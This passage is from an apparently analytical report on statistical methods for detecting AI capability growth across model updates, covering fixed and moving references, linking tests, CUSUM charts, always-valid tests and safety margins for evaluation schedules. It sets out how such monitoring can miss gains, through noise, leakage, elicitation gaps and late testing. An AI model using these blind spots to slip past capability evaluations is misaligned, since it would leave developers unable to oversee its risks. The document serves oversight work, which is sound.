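When the proposals rose and fell in quality, Baseline did badly. The starting model had a sensitivity of about 70%, so once the approved software had reached 80%, a proposal at 75% could still pass easily despite being clearly worse than the current model. Averaged over the whole run, Baseline's sensitivity was 76.6%, hardly better than the 76.2% from approving every proposal. Reset averaged 79.1%, the best of all the rules. A fixed reference stops the software from falling far below its starting point, but it lets a manufacturer lose everything gained since then.

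BAC and BABR avoided both failures by comparing each proposal with all earlier approved models, though this made them slower. In another simulation, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. Average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under BAC and 75.7% under BABR, compared with 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when every proposal was approved. The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. When the ranking of the models kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the first model would have given 77.3%.

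### From losses to gains

Feng and colleagues studied losses of accuracy, whereas capability evaluations are used to detect gains. But if each version is allowed to exceed the last by a small amount, the permitted gains add up just as permitted losses do.

In capability testing, however, the burden of proof is usually reversed. The simulated manufacturer had to show that each update was acceptable, so a noisy test led to fewer approvals, and even Reset approved fewer than ten models in 200 steps. An AI developer who investigates only after a significant gain lets an update pass unless the test shows a change, so noise makes updates more likely to pass. The developer in the running example passes 93% of them. Training is also meant to increase capability, while a manufacturer has no reason to want worse diagnoses. Unnoticed drift could therefore be faster in capability testing than in these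 simulations.

Comparing with a fixed version also has a weakness. From version 7 of the running example onwards, a comparison with the starting version will usually show a significant gain, even if capability stops growing. The developer can then no longer tell from the result whether capability has changed since it last acted. If the developer examines version 7 thoroughly and adjusts the safeguards to match, it makes sense to compare later versions with version 7. On the same test, further gains of the same size would then become detectable about seven updates later. The reference should move only after a thorough assessment, as it did under Anthropic's former policy, and not with every release.

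Another of Feng and colleagues' simulations shows how small improvements can add up until a test detects them, if the reference stays fixed. The developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, and each retraining improved it slightly. Reset often failed to confirm an individual improvement. But it compared each proposal with the last approved model, not the last proposed one, so unconfirmed improvements accumulated until one proposal was good enough to pass. Reset approved only 4.5 models on average, compared with 39 when every proposal was approved, and finished with almost the same accuracy.

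### What a fixed reference costs

The older the reference, the harder it is to keep the comparison fair, partly because models become too capable for the test to measure. By early 2026, they had nearly reached that point on METR's enlarged set of tasks. Scores near the maximum still show the total gain since an early version, but they hide further growth. If the model in the running example kept improving in ability at the same rate, another 24 updates would raise its score from 62% to about 92%. Its lead over the starting version would be obvious, but the next twelve updates could add no more than about 8 points.

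A test in use for years also has more time to leak into training data. This creates false gains especially when the reference is old, because the old version was trained before the leak and the new one after it. METR checked for this by recalculating horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

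Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had failed every attempt, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this type. Still, it is hard to tell a leak from a real improvement when the result depends on only a few tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but each time a developer adds more of them, new scores become less directly comparable with old ones.

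Agent software changes too. METR moved from its own program, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect. A tester who compared an old Vivaria score with a new Inspect score would have understated any gain since GPT-4o by about a third. Rerunning the old model with the new software solves the problem if the old model is still available.

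Older models often can't easily be tested again. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Some were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR left out others because they had been far from the best models of their time. Developers are better placed than outside testers because they can keep the weights of every version they may want to test again. Keeping the answers to each task also helps. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, it could recalculate the horizons from stored results without running any model again.

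### Linking an old test to a new one

A developer that has to replace its test can still compare versions scored on the old test with versions scored on the new one if the two tests share some tasks. In item response theory, only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the results, so each test's scale has its own arbitrary zero. The shared tasks show how far apart the two zeros are.

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task on the old test from the models that took it, then do the same for the new test.
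2. Compare the average difficulty of the shared tasks on both scales. Suppose it is 0.3 on the old scale and −1.1 on the new one. The shared tasks have not changed, so the offset is 1.4.
3. Add the offset to abilities measured on the new test. A version at 0.2 on the new scale is at 1.6 on the old one. If the reference version stood at −0.5 on the old test, the cumulative gain is 2.1 units.

This works only if the shared tasks have the same difficulty relative to the other tasks in both tests. If the shared tasks have leaked in the meantime, newer models score higher on them than they otherwise would, which makes the offset too large and exaggerates the gain.

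METR's revision of its test shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a comparison. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, kept 155 (102 of them unchanged), and added 73. Both versions measure difficulty in human working time, so they share a scale with no offset. Yet GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Mixing the two tests, by dividing GPT-5's new value by GPT-4's old one, gives 25. Random variation accounts for part of these differences, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Any comparison over a long period should therefore measure both models on the same tasks.

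The Epoch index links tests through shared models instead of shared tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of them can be placed on the same scale. The slope also affects which steps a benchmark can detect. An average record step of 1.8 index points raises the score of a model at the benchmark's own level by about 9 percentage points on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, but by less than 4 on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

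Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, describes the work as an early attempt and calls for better infrastructure to make scores comparable. The index measures broad ability, so a gain in one dangerous skill might hardly move it. (Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.) The company refits all the values together as results come in, so a model's value can change after the model is released. In an Epoch AI table from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, so the last record in the chain appears only in the later table. Meta's Muse Spark fell by 2 points between the same two tables, slightly more than the average step between records. A comparison of two models should therefore use values from the same table.

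Linking tests adds error. If the difficulty of each shared task shifts at random by about 0.5 units between two tests, an offset estimated from 25 shared tasks has a standard error of 0.1 units, or about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. After four changes of test, each linked only to the one before, the standard error is 0.2 units. A bias such as leakage can grow faster, since it may push every link in the same direction. Linking each test only to its predecessor therefore has the same weakness as a moving reference. A developer that still has the old weights can avoid the chain by running the reference version on the newest test. If that test is so hard that the old version fails nearly everything, the comparison has to go through a version in between.

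## Pooling evidence over many updates

A developer who has tested every version in the running example has thirteen scores, but comparing the first version with the last uses only two of them. The other eleven also contain information about growth. Combining the scores can reveal a trend that no single step shows, but it also creates more opportunities for a false alarm by chance.

### False alarms from repeated testing

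Suppose twelve updates change nothing, and the developer tests each one at a 5% false-alarm rate, with fresh questions for both versions every time. Each test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

After 45 updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 90% if the tests are independent. If the developer compares every new version with the same stored score for the starting version, the comparisons share the noise in that score, which lowers the chance over twelve updates to about 32%. The false alarms then tend to come in runs, because an unluckily low starting score makes every later version look better.

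Companies that run A/B tests, which show different versions of a web page to random groups of visitors, have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when the people running a test watch the results continuously and use them to decide when to stop.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% false-positive rate equally among the planned tests. With twelve tests, each gets 0.42%. This raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect on 200 questions from 14 to 18.5 points. The comparison with the starting version then reaches 80% power at the tenth update instead of the seventh.

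### A line through all the scores

A fitted trend needs only one test. The developer numbers the versions x = 0, 1, … 12, writes y for their scores, and calculates the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

slope = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)².

Here x̄ is the average version number, 6. Scores far from the middle of the series get the most weight. If the scores have independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, then

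SE(slope) = σ / √Σ(x − x̄)².

For thirteen versions, the sum under the square root is 182. With σ = 3.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.26 points per update. The true slope of 2 points per update is therefore about 7.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.8 for the difference between only the first and last versions.

However, the line detects the growth only slightly sooner. After two updates the methods are identical, because the middle of three scores has no effect on the slope. After six updates, the line's slope is on average 3.0 standard errors above zero, which gives it an 85% chance of a significant result. The simple comparison averages 2.4 standard errors, which gives it a 67% chance, and it reaches 80% one update later. The line's large lead comes mostly after both methods have probably detected the gain. These figures assume that the developer tests once, at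 a time chosen in advance. With Bonferroni's correction for twelve tests, the line reaches an 80% chance of detection at the eighth update and the simple comparison at the tenth.

Fitting a line to the scores works well when growth is steady. If all 24 points arrived with the last update, the line's slope would be only 3.0 standard errors from zero, while comparing only the first and last scores would still give 4.8. If the developer still has both of those models, a new testing budget is better spent on them alone. Splitting the 2,600 questions from thirteen 200-question tests evenly between the two would put the same gain at about 12 standard errors. The line is useful when the scores already exist and retesting would be expensive or impossible.

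### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the tester checks the evidence after every answer and stops once it favors one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Both hypotheses must be specific, for example that a new version of the model has a success rate of 38%, as at the start, or 52%, as after seven updates. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish use a test of this kind for patches.

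1. Start a running total at zero.
2. For each right answer, add log(0.52/0.38) = 0.31. For each wrong one, add log(0.48/0.62) = −0.26. These are the logarithms of how much more probable the answer is at 52% than at 38%.
3. Stop and conclude 52% if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and β the accepted chance of missing the gain. With α = 5% and β = 20%, this upper limit is 2.77.
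4. Stop and conclude 38% if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)), here −1.56.

The test takes about 47 questions on average if the true rate is 52% and 34 if it is 38%. A one-sided test with a fixed number of questions needs about 76 for the same error rates. If the true rate is 45%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the first test usually takes longer, and whichever hypothesis it accepts is wrong.

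This test works well for one version but badly for monitoring a long series. It ends once it has concluded "no change", so a later gain goes unnoticed. Removing the lower limit doesn't solve the problem, because each unchanged version would lower the total by about 8 over 200 questions, and ten would leave it near −80. A version at 52% would raise the total by about 8, so it would take ten such versions to get back to zero.

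### The cumulative-sum chart

E. S. Page's cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), published in 1954, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero. For a series of scores x₁, x₂, … the rule is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − T − K), with C₀ = 0,

and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit H. T is the expected score if nothing has changed, and K is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from adding up. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is proportional to the score minus T minus half the change in question, so K should be half the smallest jump worth detecting.

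In the running example, a chart designed for a jump of one standard deviation (3.5 points) has K = 1.8. A common choice for H is four standard deviations, or 14 points. With T = 38 and no noise, the scores of 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 give totals of 0.2, 2.4, 6.6, 12.8 and 21.0, so the chart signals at the fifth update. With noise, it signals by then in more than 80% of cases, and its chance of a false alarm over all twelve updates is below 4%.

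Much of this advantage comes from assuming that T is known exactly. If the 38% were known exactly, a single planned test of the fifth version would also have about 80% power. If T comes from one run of 200 questions and is 3.5 points too low, the error looks like a real jump on the chart and triggers a false alarm after about eight evaluations on average. A developer using a CUSUM chart should therefore test the starting version on several thousand questions.

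Page designed the chart to be practical, and the theory came later. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined the worst-case delay as the longest average wait for an alarm across all possible times of the change and all possible earlier data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the proof that Page's chart comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the chart is exactly optimal. No procedure with at least the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009).

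The theorem assumes independent observations, a sudden change, and known distributions before and after the change. A model that gains 2 points with every update improves gradually, so it doesn't fit the second assumption. The chart still works, as the calculation shows, but another method could detect the gains sooner.

The main alternative to CUSUM in industry is the older Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that ignoring past measurements makes the Shewhart chart simple but can cause unacceptable delays in detecting small changes. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) gives an example from escalator maintenance, in which the times between faults and the repair times both became shorter. By the sixteenth observation, the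 CUSUM total was high enough for an alarm even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised no alarm at a setting that allows one false alarm in 50.

*Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) tests a chart that averages all measurements, giving recent ones more weight. In some of the noisier settings, it detected upward shifts of 1% to 5% with delays roughly 15% to 40% shorter than a Shewhart chart's. For shifts of 10% or more, the difference disappeared, and both charts signalled within one or two inspections.

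### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Raising the limit H makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. The next table uses a standard approximation for a CUSUM chart on the running example's test, with K = 1.8 and an exactly known starting rate. It gives averages, counted in evaluations, for a sudden change that then persists:

| Limit H | Time to a false alarm | Delay for a 3.5-point jump | Delay for a 1.8-point jump |
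|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 points | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 14.1 points | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 17.7 points | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 21.2 points | 2,600 | 12 | 51 |

For the larger jump, each step up in H nearly triples the time to a false alarm and delays detection by only two more evaluations, because the delay grows with the logarithm of that time. For a jump half as large, the same step adds ten or more evaluations to the delay.

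Very small changes take a long time to detect with any method. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a simulated series whose average rises by 0.1 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.35 points on the 200-question test. The rise is too small to see by eye, and a detection algorithm that is optimal under its assumptions needed around 500 samples after the change to find it. No developer releases 500 versions of a model, so detecting a change that small requires a larger test.

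Occasional extreme results also make false alarms more frequent. In the simulations in *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019), an ordinary CUSUM chart took 501 samples on average to give a false alarm on normal data. When 6% of the data came from a distribution with two and a half times the spread, the average fell to 265. For a version based on medians, it fell only from 502 to 430, though that version was slower to find real changes. Agent tests that sometimes fail because of a server fault produce this kind of data.

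### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm. Always-valid tests instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens, however often the tester checks the results.

The quantity Λ measures how much more probable the results so far are if capability has changed than if it hasn't, averaged over the possible sizes of the change. If nothing has changed, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds. The gambler's average stays at 1 however long the game lasts, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer who raises an alarm only when Λ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

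For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, let S be the sum of the first n deviations from the starting rate, and τ the typical size of change that the developer expects. Then

Λ = √(σ²/(σ² + nτ²)) × exp(τ²S² / (2σ²(σ² + nτ²))).

In the running example, with σ = 3.5, τ = 4, a known starting rate and no noise, Λ is 0.7, 0.9, 2.1, 11 and about 190 after the first five updates. The alarm comes at the fifth update, as it does with the CUSUM chart.

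The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one planned look. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) uses confidence sequences to control the error rate at every point in time. With the formula above, each interval in the sequence extends at least 3.0 standard errors to either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval, so matching the ordinary width takes about 2.4 times as much data.

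Businesses already use these methods. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service from the software company Adobe that lets customers watch an experiment continuously and stop it when they like. The paper reports tests of the approach on simulated data and thousands of real experiments.

Because S includes every version since the start, a long period without growth delays detection. If fifty unchanged versions came before the growth in the running example, Λ would reach 20 at the ninth growing version instead of the fifth. The CUSUM chart would still signal at the fifth, because its total would have stayed near zero during the unchanged versions.

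### Slow growth takes longer to find, but how much is there by then?

Every method needs more updates to detect slower growth, but the total capability gain by the time of detection depends on the method. The next table gives the number of updates needed for 80% power on the 200-question test, with the total gain by then in brackets. The first two methods test once, at a planned time. The third compares every new version with the starting version and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% across an unlimited series of tests by running test number i at a significance level of 5%/(i(i + 1)).

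| Gain per update | First version against last | Fitted line | Repeated comparison with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 (14 points) | 6 (12 points) | 11 (22 points) |
| 1 point | 14 (14 points) | 10 (10 points) | 24 (24 points) |
| 0.5 points | 28 (14 points) | 16 (8 points) | 52 (26 points) |

A comparison of two scores requires the same 14-point gain however slowly it accumulates. The line benefits from slow growth because the developer collects more scores along the way. Repeated comparison does worse with slow growth because each test gets a smaller share of the budget and therefore a stricter threshold. The CUSUM chart, like the line, benefits from slow growth. Without noise, it signals after 5 updates of 2 points each, a total of 10, or after 11 updates of half a point each, a total of 5.5.

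Slow growth is not necessarily more dangerous than fast growth. If the developer evaluates every update, keeps all the scores and fits a line to them, less gain can build up before detection as the steps get smaller. If the developer tests once a month regardless of the number of updates, only the growth per month matters.

### Detecting an acceleration

Growth in AI capability is expected, so a developer or a government may care more about whether it has sped up, which is much harder to detect. Suppose growth in the running example doubled from 2 to 4 points per update halfway through. After six faster updates, the change in slope would be only 1.9 standard errors, so the developer would have about an even chance of a significant result, even if they knew when the speedup began.

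*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this with artificial data. Its simulated models improve at 0.55 units a year on the common scale, the same rate as the real frontier, until growth speeds up by a factor of two, four or eight. A typical setup has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimates every model's capability from the benchmark scores alone, fits two joined lines to the best models at each point in time, and reports an acceleration if the second line is sufficiently steeper than the first.

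With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method found a doubling within two to three months. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to the delay. Noise mattered most: raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. (The published formula adds noise to capability only before the acceleration. If the simulations did the same, the real delays would be longer.)

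This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. The paper calls the method "fairly *ad hoc*", recommends it only for flagging cases to investigate, and suggests that sequential testing methods might do better.

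On real data, the method estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the twofold threshold. The overall growth estimate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) is nearly ten standard errors from zero, so the growth is clear even though neighbouring record holders on the related Epoch index are hard to tell apart.

### How Meta finds regressions of 0.005%

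Large software companies face a similar accumulation problem with performance regressions, which are code changes that make a program use slightly more computing power. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 800 regressions a year on one of Meta's computing platforms. About a tenth of them raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, yet together these would waste around 4,000 servers if nobody caught them.

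FBDetect monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services. Its smallest detectable change is proportional to √(variance/n), as in a capability evaluation. Even with Meta's millions of servers, collecting enough data on whole programs to detect small changes would take weeks to years, so the system measures small parts of each program separately. A regression of 0.005% of total processor use is a 5% rise in a part that accounts for 0.1% of the total, and that part's use is much less noisy than the total.

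Scoring related questions as a group can make a small capability gain somewhat easier to detect. Suppose an update raises the score by 20 percentage points on 20 related questions out of 200 and changes nothing elsewhere. The total score rises by 2 percentage points, or 0.4 standard errors, while the score on the 20 questions rises by 1.3 standard errors. But a developer who checks ten such groups separately has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per update when nothing has changed.

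To find sudden changes, FBDetect combines CUSUM with a second algorithm and then tests for significance at the 1% level. A separate detector for gradual change removes regular cycles and compares the trend at the end of the period with an earlier baseline, ignoring sudden jumps.

In one month, the first detector found 3.96 million possible changes on the same platform. Most were real but temporary shifts in the data, caused by things like server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic. Filters removed temporary changes, duplicates and cases where resource use had only moved between parts of a program, leaving 217 reports from the two detectors combined. Developers explicitly judged 70 of these, confirming 49 as true regressions and rejecting 21. In 15 of the rejected reports, resource use had only moved.

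The case shows that an organisation can routinely detect very small changes if it has enough data and filters out disturbances that the statistical test does not model. Meta also tests changes before release, and *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for this that can detect regressions as small as 0.01%. An AI developer with a dozen scores has far less data, and a capability score takes much more work to produce than a reading of processor use.

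### When a trend misleads

All these methods add up anything that pushes scores in one direction, including errors. Suppose the model never changes, but a better-equipped test setup adds 6 points to each of the last six of thirteen scores. The fitted line then rises by 0.7 points per update, a slope 2.6 standard errors above zero. Rerunning an old version on the new setup would reveal the error.

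Reusing one set of questions makes the slope more precise, as it does when comparing two versions. But if the developer also uses those questions to decide which updates to keep, the trend becomes unreliable. Suppose the true effects of proposed updates average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and how well each update happens to suit these questions adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer keeps every update that raises the score, then after twelve accepted updates the test score would have risen by about 21 points, but the success rate on fresh questions by only about 4. Running the same questions more times would still show a rise of about 21 points. To measure the real trend, the developer needs a second set of questions that isn't used to choose updates.

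Training aimed at well-known benchmarks could have a similar effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published their own results with ten on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about two months of progress at the recent rate. The difference was not significant, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. Such an advantage would distort the trend's slope only if it grew over time.

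Even an accurate trend shows only that capability is growing, not that it is near a dangerous level. The Rosetta Stone paper says it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. A trend is more informative about danger when the threshold is on the same scale. If the running example had an alarm level of 70%, the fitted line would put the model 8 points below it after the twelfth update, or four updates away. Allowing for uncertainty in the line, the 95% range is about two to eight updates, provided that growth continues at the same rate. The forecast also depends on whether the test measures the dangerous capability. If the 200 questions measure general programming but the danger lies in finding security flaws, the model could cross the dangerous level while the line still showed several updates to go.

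## How often to evaluate, and what should trigger it

A comparison with a fixed version shows growth only up to the most recent test. If a developer tests too late, premise 4, that no comparison spans enough updates, can therefore hold even with a precise test and a suitable reference version. Whether the growth in the meantime matters (premise 5) depends on the safety margin, the distance between the capability level that raises an alarm and the level that would be dangerous.

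### How wide the safety margin has to be

Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards when a model's score reaches an alarm level A, and the model becomes dangerous at a true success rate of D. Capability grows by g points a month. The developer evaluates every T months, then needs L months to analyse the results and act on them. The worst plausible case goes like this:

1. The model passes an evaluation by luck. If its true rate in the test setup is A + r, where r is 1.64 standard errors, one run still has a 5% chance of scoring below A.
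2. Somebody with better prompts and tools gets more out of the model than the test did. Call this elicitation gap e. The real capability is then A + r + e.
3. By the next evaluation, the model has gained another g × T points.
4. The alarm now sounds, but capability grows by a further g × L points before the new safeguards are in place.

To keep the model below D throughout, the developer needs

D − A > g × (T + L) + r + e.

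In the running example, suppose one update arrives each month, so g is 2 points. With an evaluation every three months and one month to respond, growth takes up 8 points of the margin. On 200 questions, r is 5.7 points. (This is less than the 14-point minimum detectable effect because the developer compares only one noisy score with a fixed line.) If the elicitation gap is 5 points, the margin must be 18.7 points. A developer who considers 80% dangerous must then set the alarm level at about 61%. With an evaluation every six months, the alarm level drops to about 55%.

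Testing more often reduces only the first term. Even a developer who tested continuously would need a margin of 12.7 points here. Moving from a six-month to a three-month schedule reduces the required margin by 6 points, so if rushed testing widens the elicitation gap by more than 6 points, the faster schedule is less safe.

Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. In a review published at the same time, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.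 The company considered the resulting risk low.

A developer can also turn the rule around to work out how long it can wait. If s is the latest score, the next evaluation should come within

T < (D − s − r − e)/g − L.

With the same figures, a model that scores 40% can go almost 14 months without another evaluation. At 60% it can go less than four months, and at 67% it needs another almost immediately. A fixed schedule therefore tests weak models too often and strong ones too late. A developer that stops training and releasing new versions as soon as the alarm sounds prevents growth during L, which is one reason a pause is useful even before anyone knows how serious the result is.

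The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that bad luck in the test, a wide elicitation gap and fast growth occur together, which will not usually happen. But it treats g as known, and g is probably the term developers know least about.

### How fast capability grows

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so their margins multiply too. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power (T + L)/d between one evaluation and the response to the next. The table shows how much growth each schedule allows, with and without a month to respond:

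| Doubling time | 3 months | 3 months plus 1 | 6 months | 6 months plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 2 months (hypothetical) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons was seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original plot, and METR's January 2026 table, before the March correction, listed 89 days for the period since 2024. After seven months, the fastest of these rates would produce a time horizon more than two and a half times as long as the slowest would.

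Noise in the test can take up even more of the margin. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. Suppose a horizon of 100 hours were dangerous. With a four-month doubling time, evaluations every six months and a month to respond, the alarm threshold would have to be set at an estimated horizon of 5.4 hours, before any allowance for elicitation. Evaluating every three months would raise the threshold to 9 hours. Keeping the six-month schedule but reducing the upper uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 would raise it to 20 hours. For a test this noisy, adding long tasks would help more than testing more often.

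Growth on real work may differ from growth on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Both gains are slightly more than 3 points a month. Under the margin rule, evaluating every three months, with a month to respond, would require a margin of about 13 points for growth alone. Evaluating every six months would require about 23.

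A rough calculation, fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. At an 80% success rate, however, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth. Both results extrapolate beyond the tasks that OpenAI reported, and the 80% result does so by a long way, but they show how strongly the growth rate depends on the success level.

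Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark charts are badly misleading, because OpenAI's horizon on real research tasks at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or well-known forecasts would predict. But a safety margin depends on the growth rate at the success level that makes a model dangerous, which can be below 80% if an attacker can try a hundred times.

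The growth rate can also change. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index may overstate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR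 found most informative.

The estimate rose as it covered more models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's newsletter post on the assessment, traces it from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's model reports to about 1.7 in the next and 1.9 in METR's. The last increase came from including unreleased models. With public models alone, according to the post, one could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. An outsider who bases an evaluation schedule on public releases could therefore assume too low a rate.

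If growth in the running example sped up by a factor of 1.9, to 3.8 points a month, the developer would have to evaluate about every five weeks instead of every three months to keep its 18.7-point margin. The interval would have to shrink to almost a third because the developer would still need a month to respond.

### Calendar, compute and observed improvement

A calendar trigger starts an evaluation after a fixed time, so nobody has to measure or notice a capability gain first. But when progress speeds up, capabilities grow more between evaluations.

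An example in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) helps compare calendar and compute triggers. If a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubles, two years of that growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. A six-month calendar trigger would then allow ninefold growth between evaluations instead of threefold. A trigger set at fourfold growth in effective compute would start an evaluation every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6, without any change to the rule.

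A trigger based on raw training compute would not have this advantage. METR was confident that the faster progress at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a developer using this trigger would have kept to its old evaluation schedule while capability grew almost twice as fast.

Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but a developer has to infer it from results. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a fourfold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what four times the training compute would have brought. The measure is therefore partly a test score and is noisy in the same way. Anthropic called it an open research question and planned to track it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

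A developer that runs a thorough evaluation only after noticing that the model has improved may need a thorough evaluation to notice the improvement. If the developer in the running example compares each version only with the one before it, using fresh questions each time, there is a 48% chance that none of the twelve updates shows a significant gain, in which case no investigation starts.

The circularity weakens if the quick test is large enough, or if the developer compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. Also requiring a full evaluation at fixed intervals limits the damage when the quick test misses everything.

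Some triggers depend on how people use a model. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic's next risk report to cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can check this condition without measuring capability, and a model that staff trust with such work has probably improved in ways that matter.

### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

Version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment once a model reached either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Anthropic wanted to finish the testing and the decision within about a month of that point. Under the six-month condition, up to about seven months could pass between one assessment and the decision that followed the next one. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in that time.

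Version 2.2 contained most parts of the margin rule, though not as a formula. Anthropic had to forecast how much results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of evaluations. It also had to leave room for improvements that a moderately well-funded outsider could make. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, so that the next evaluation came sooner.

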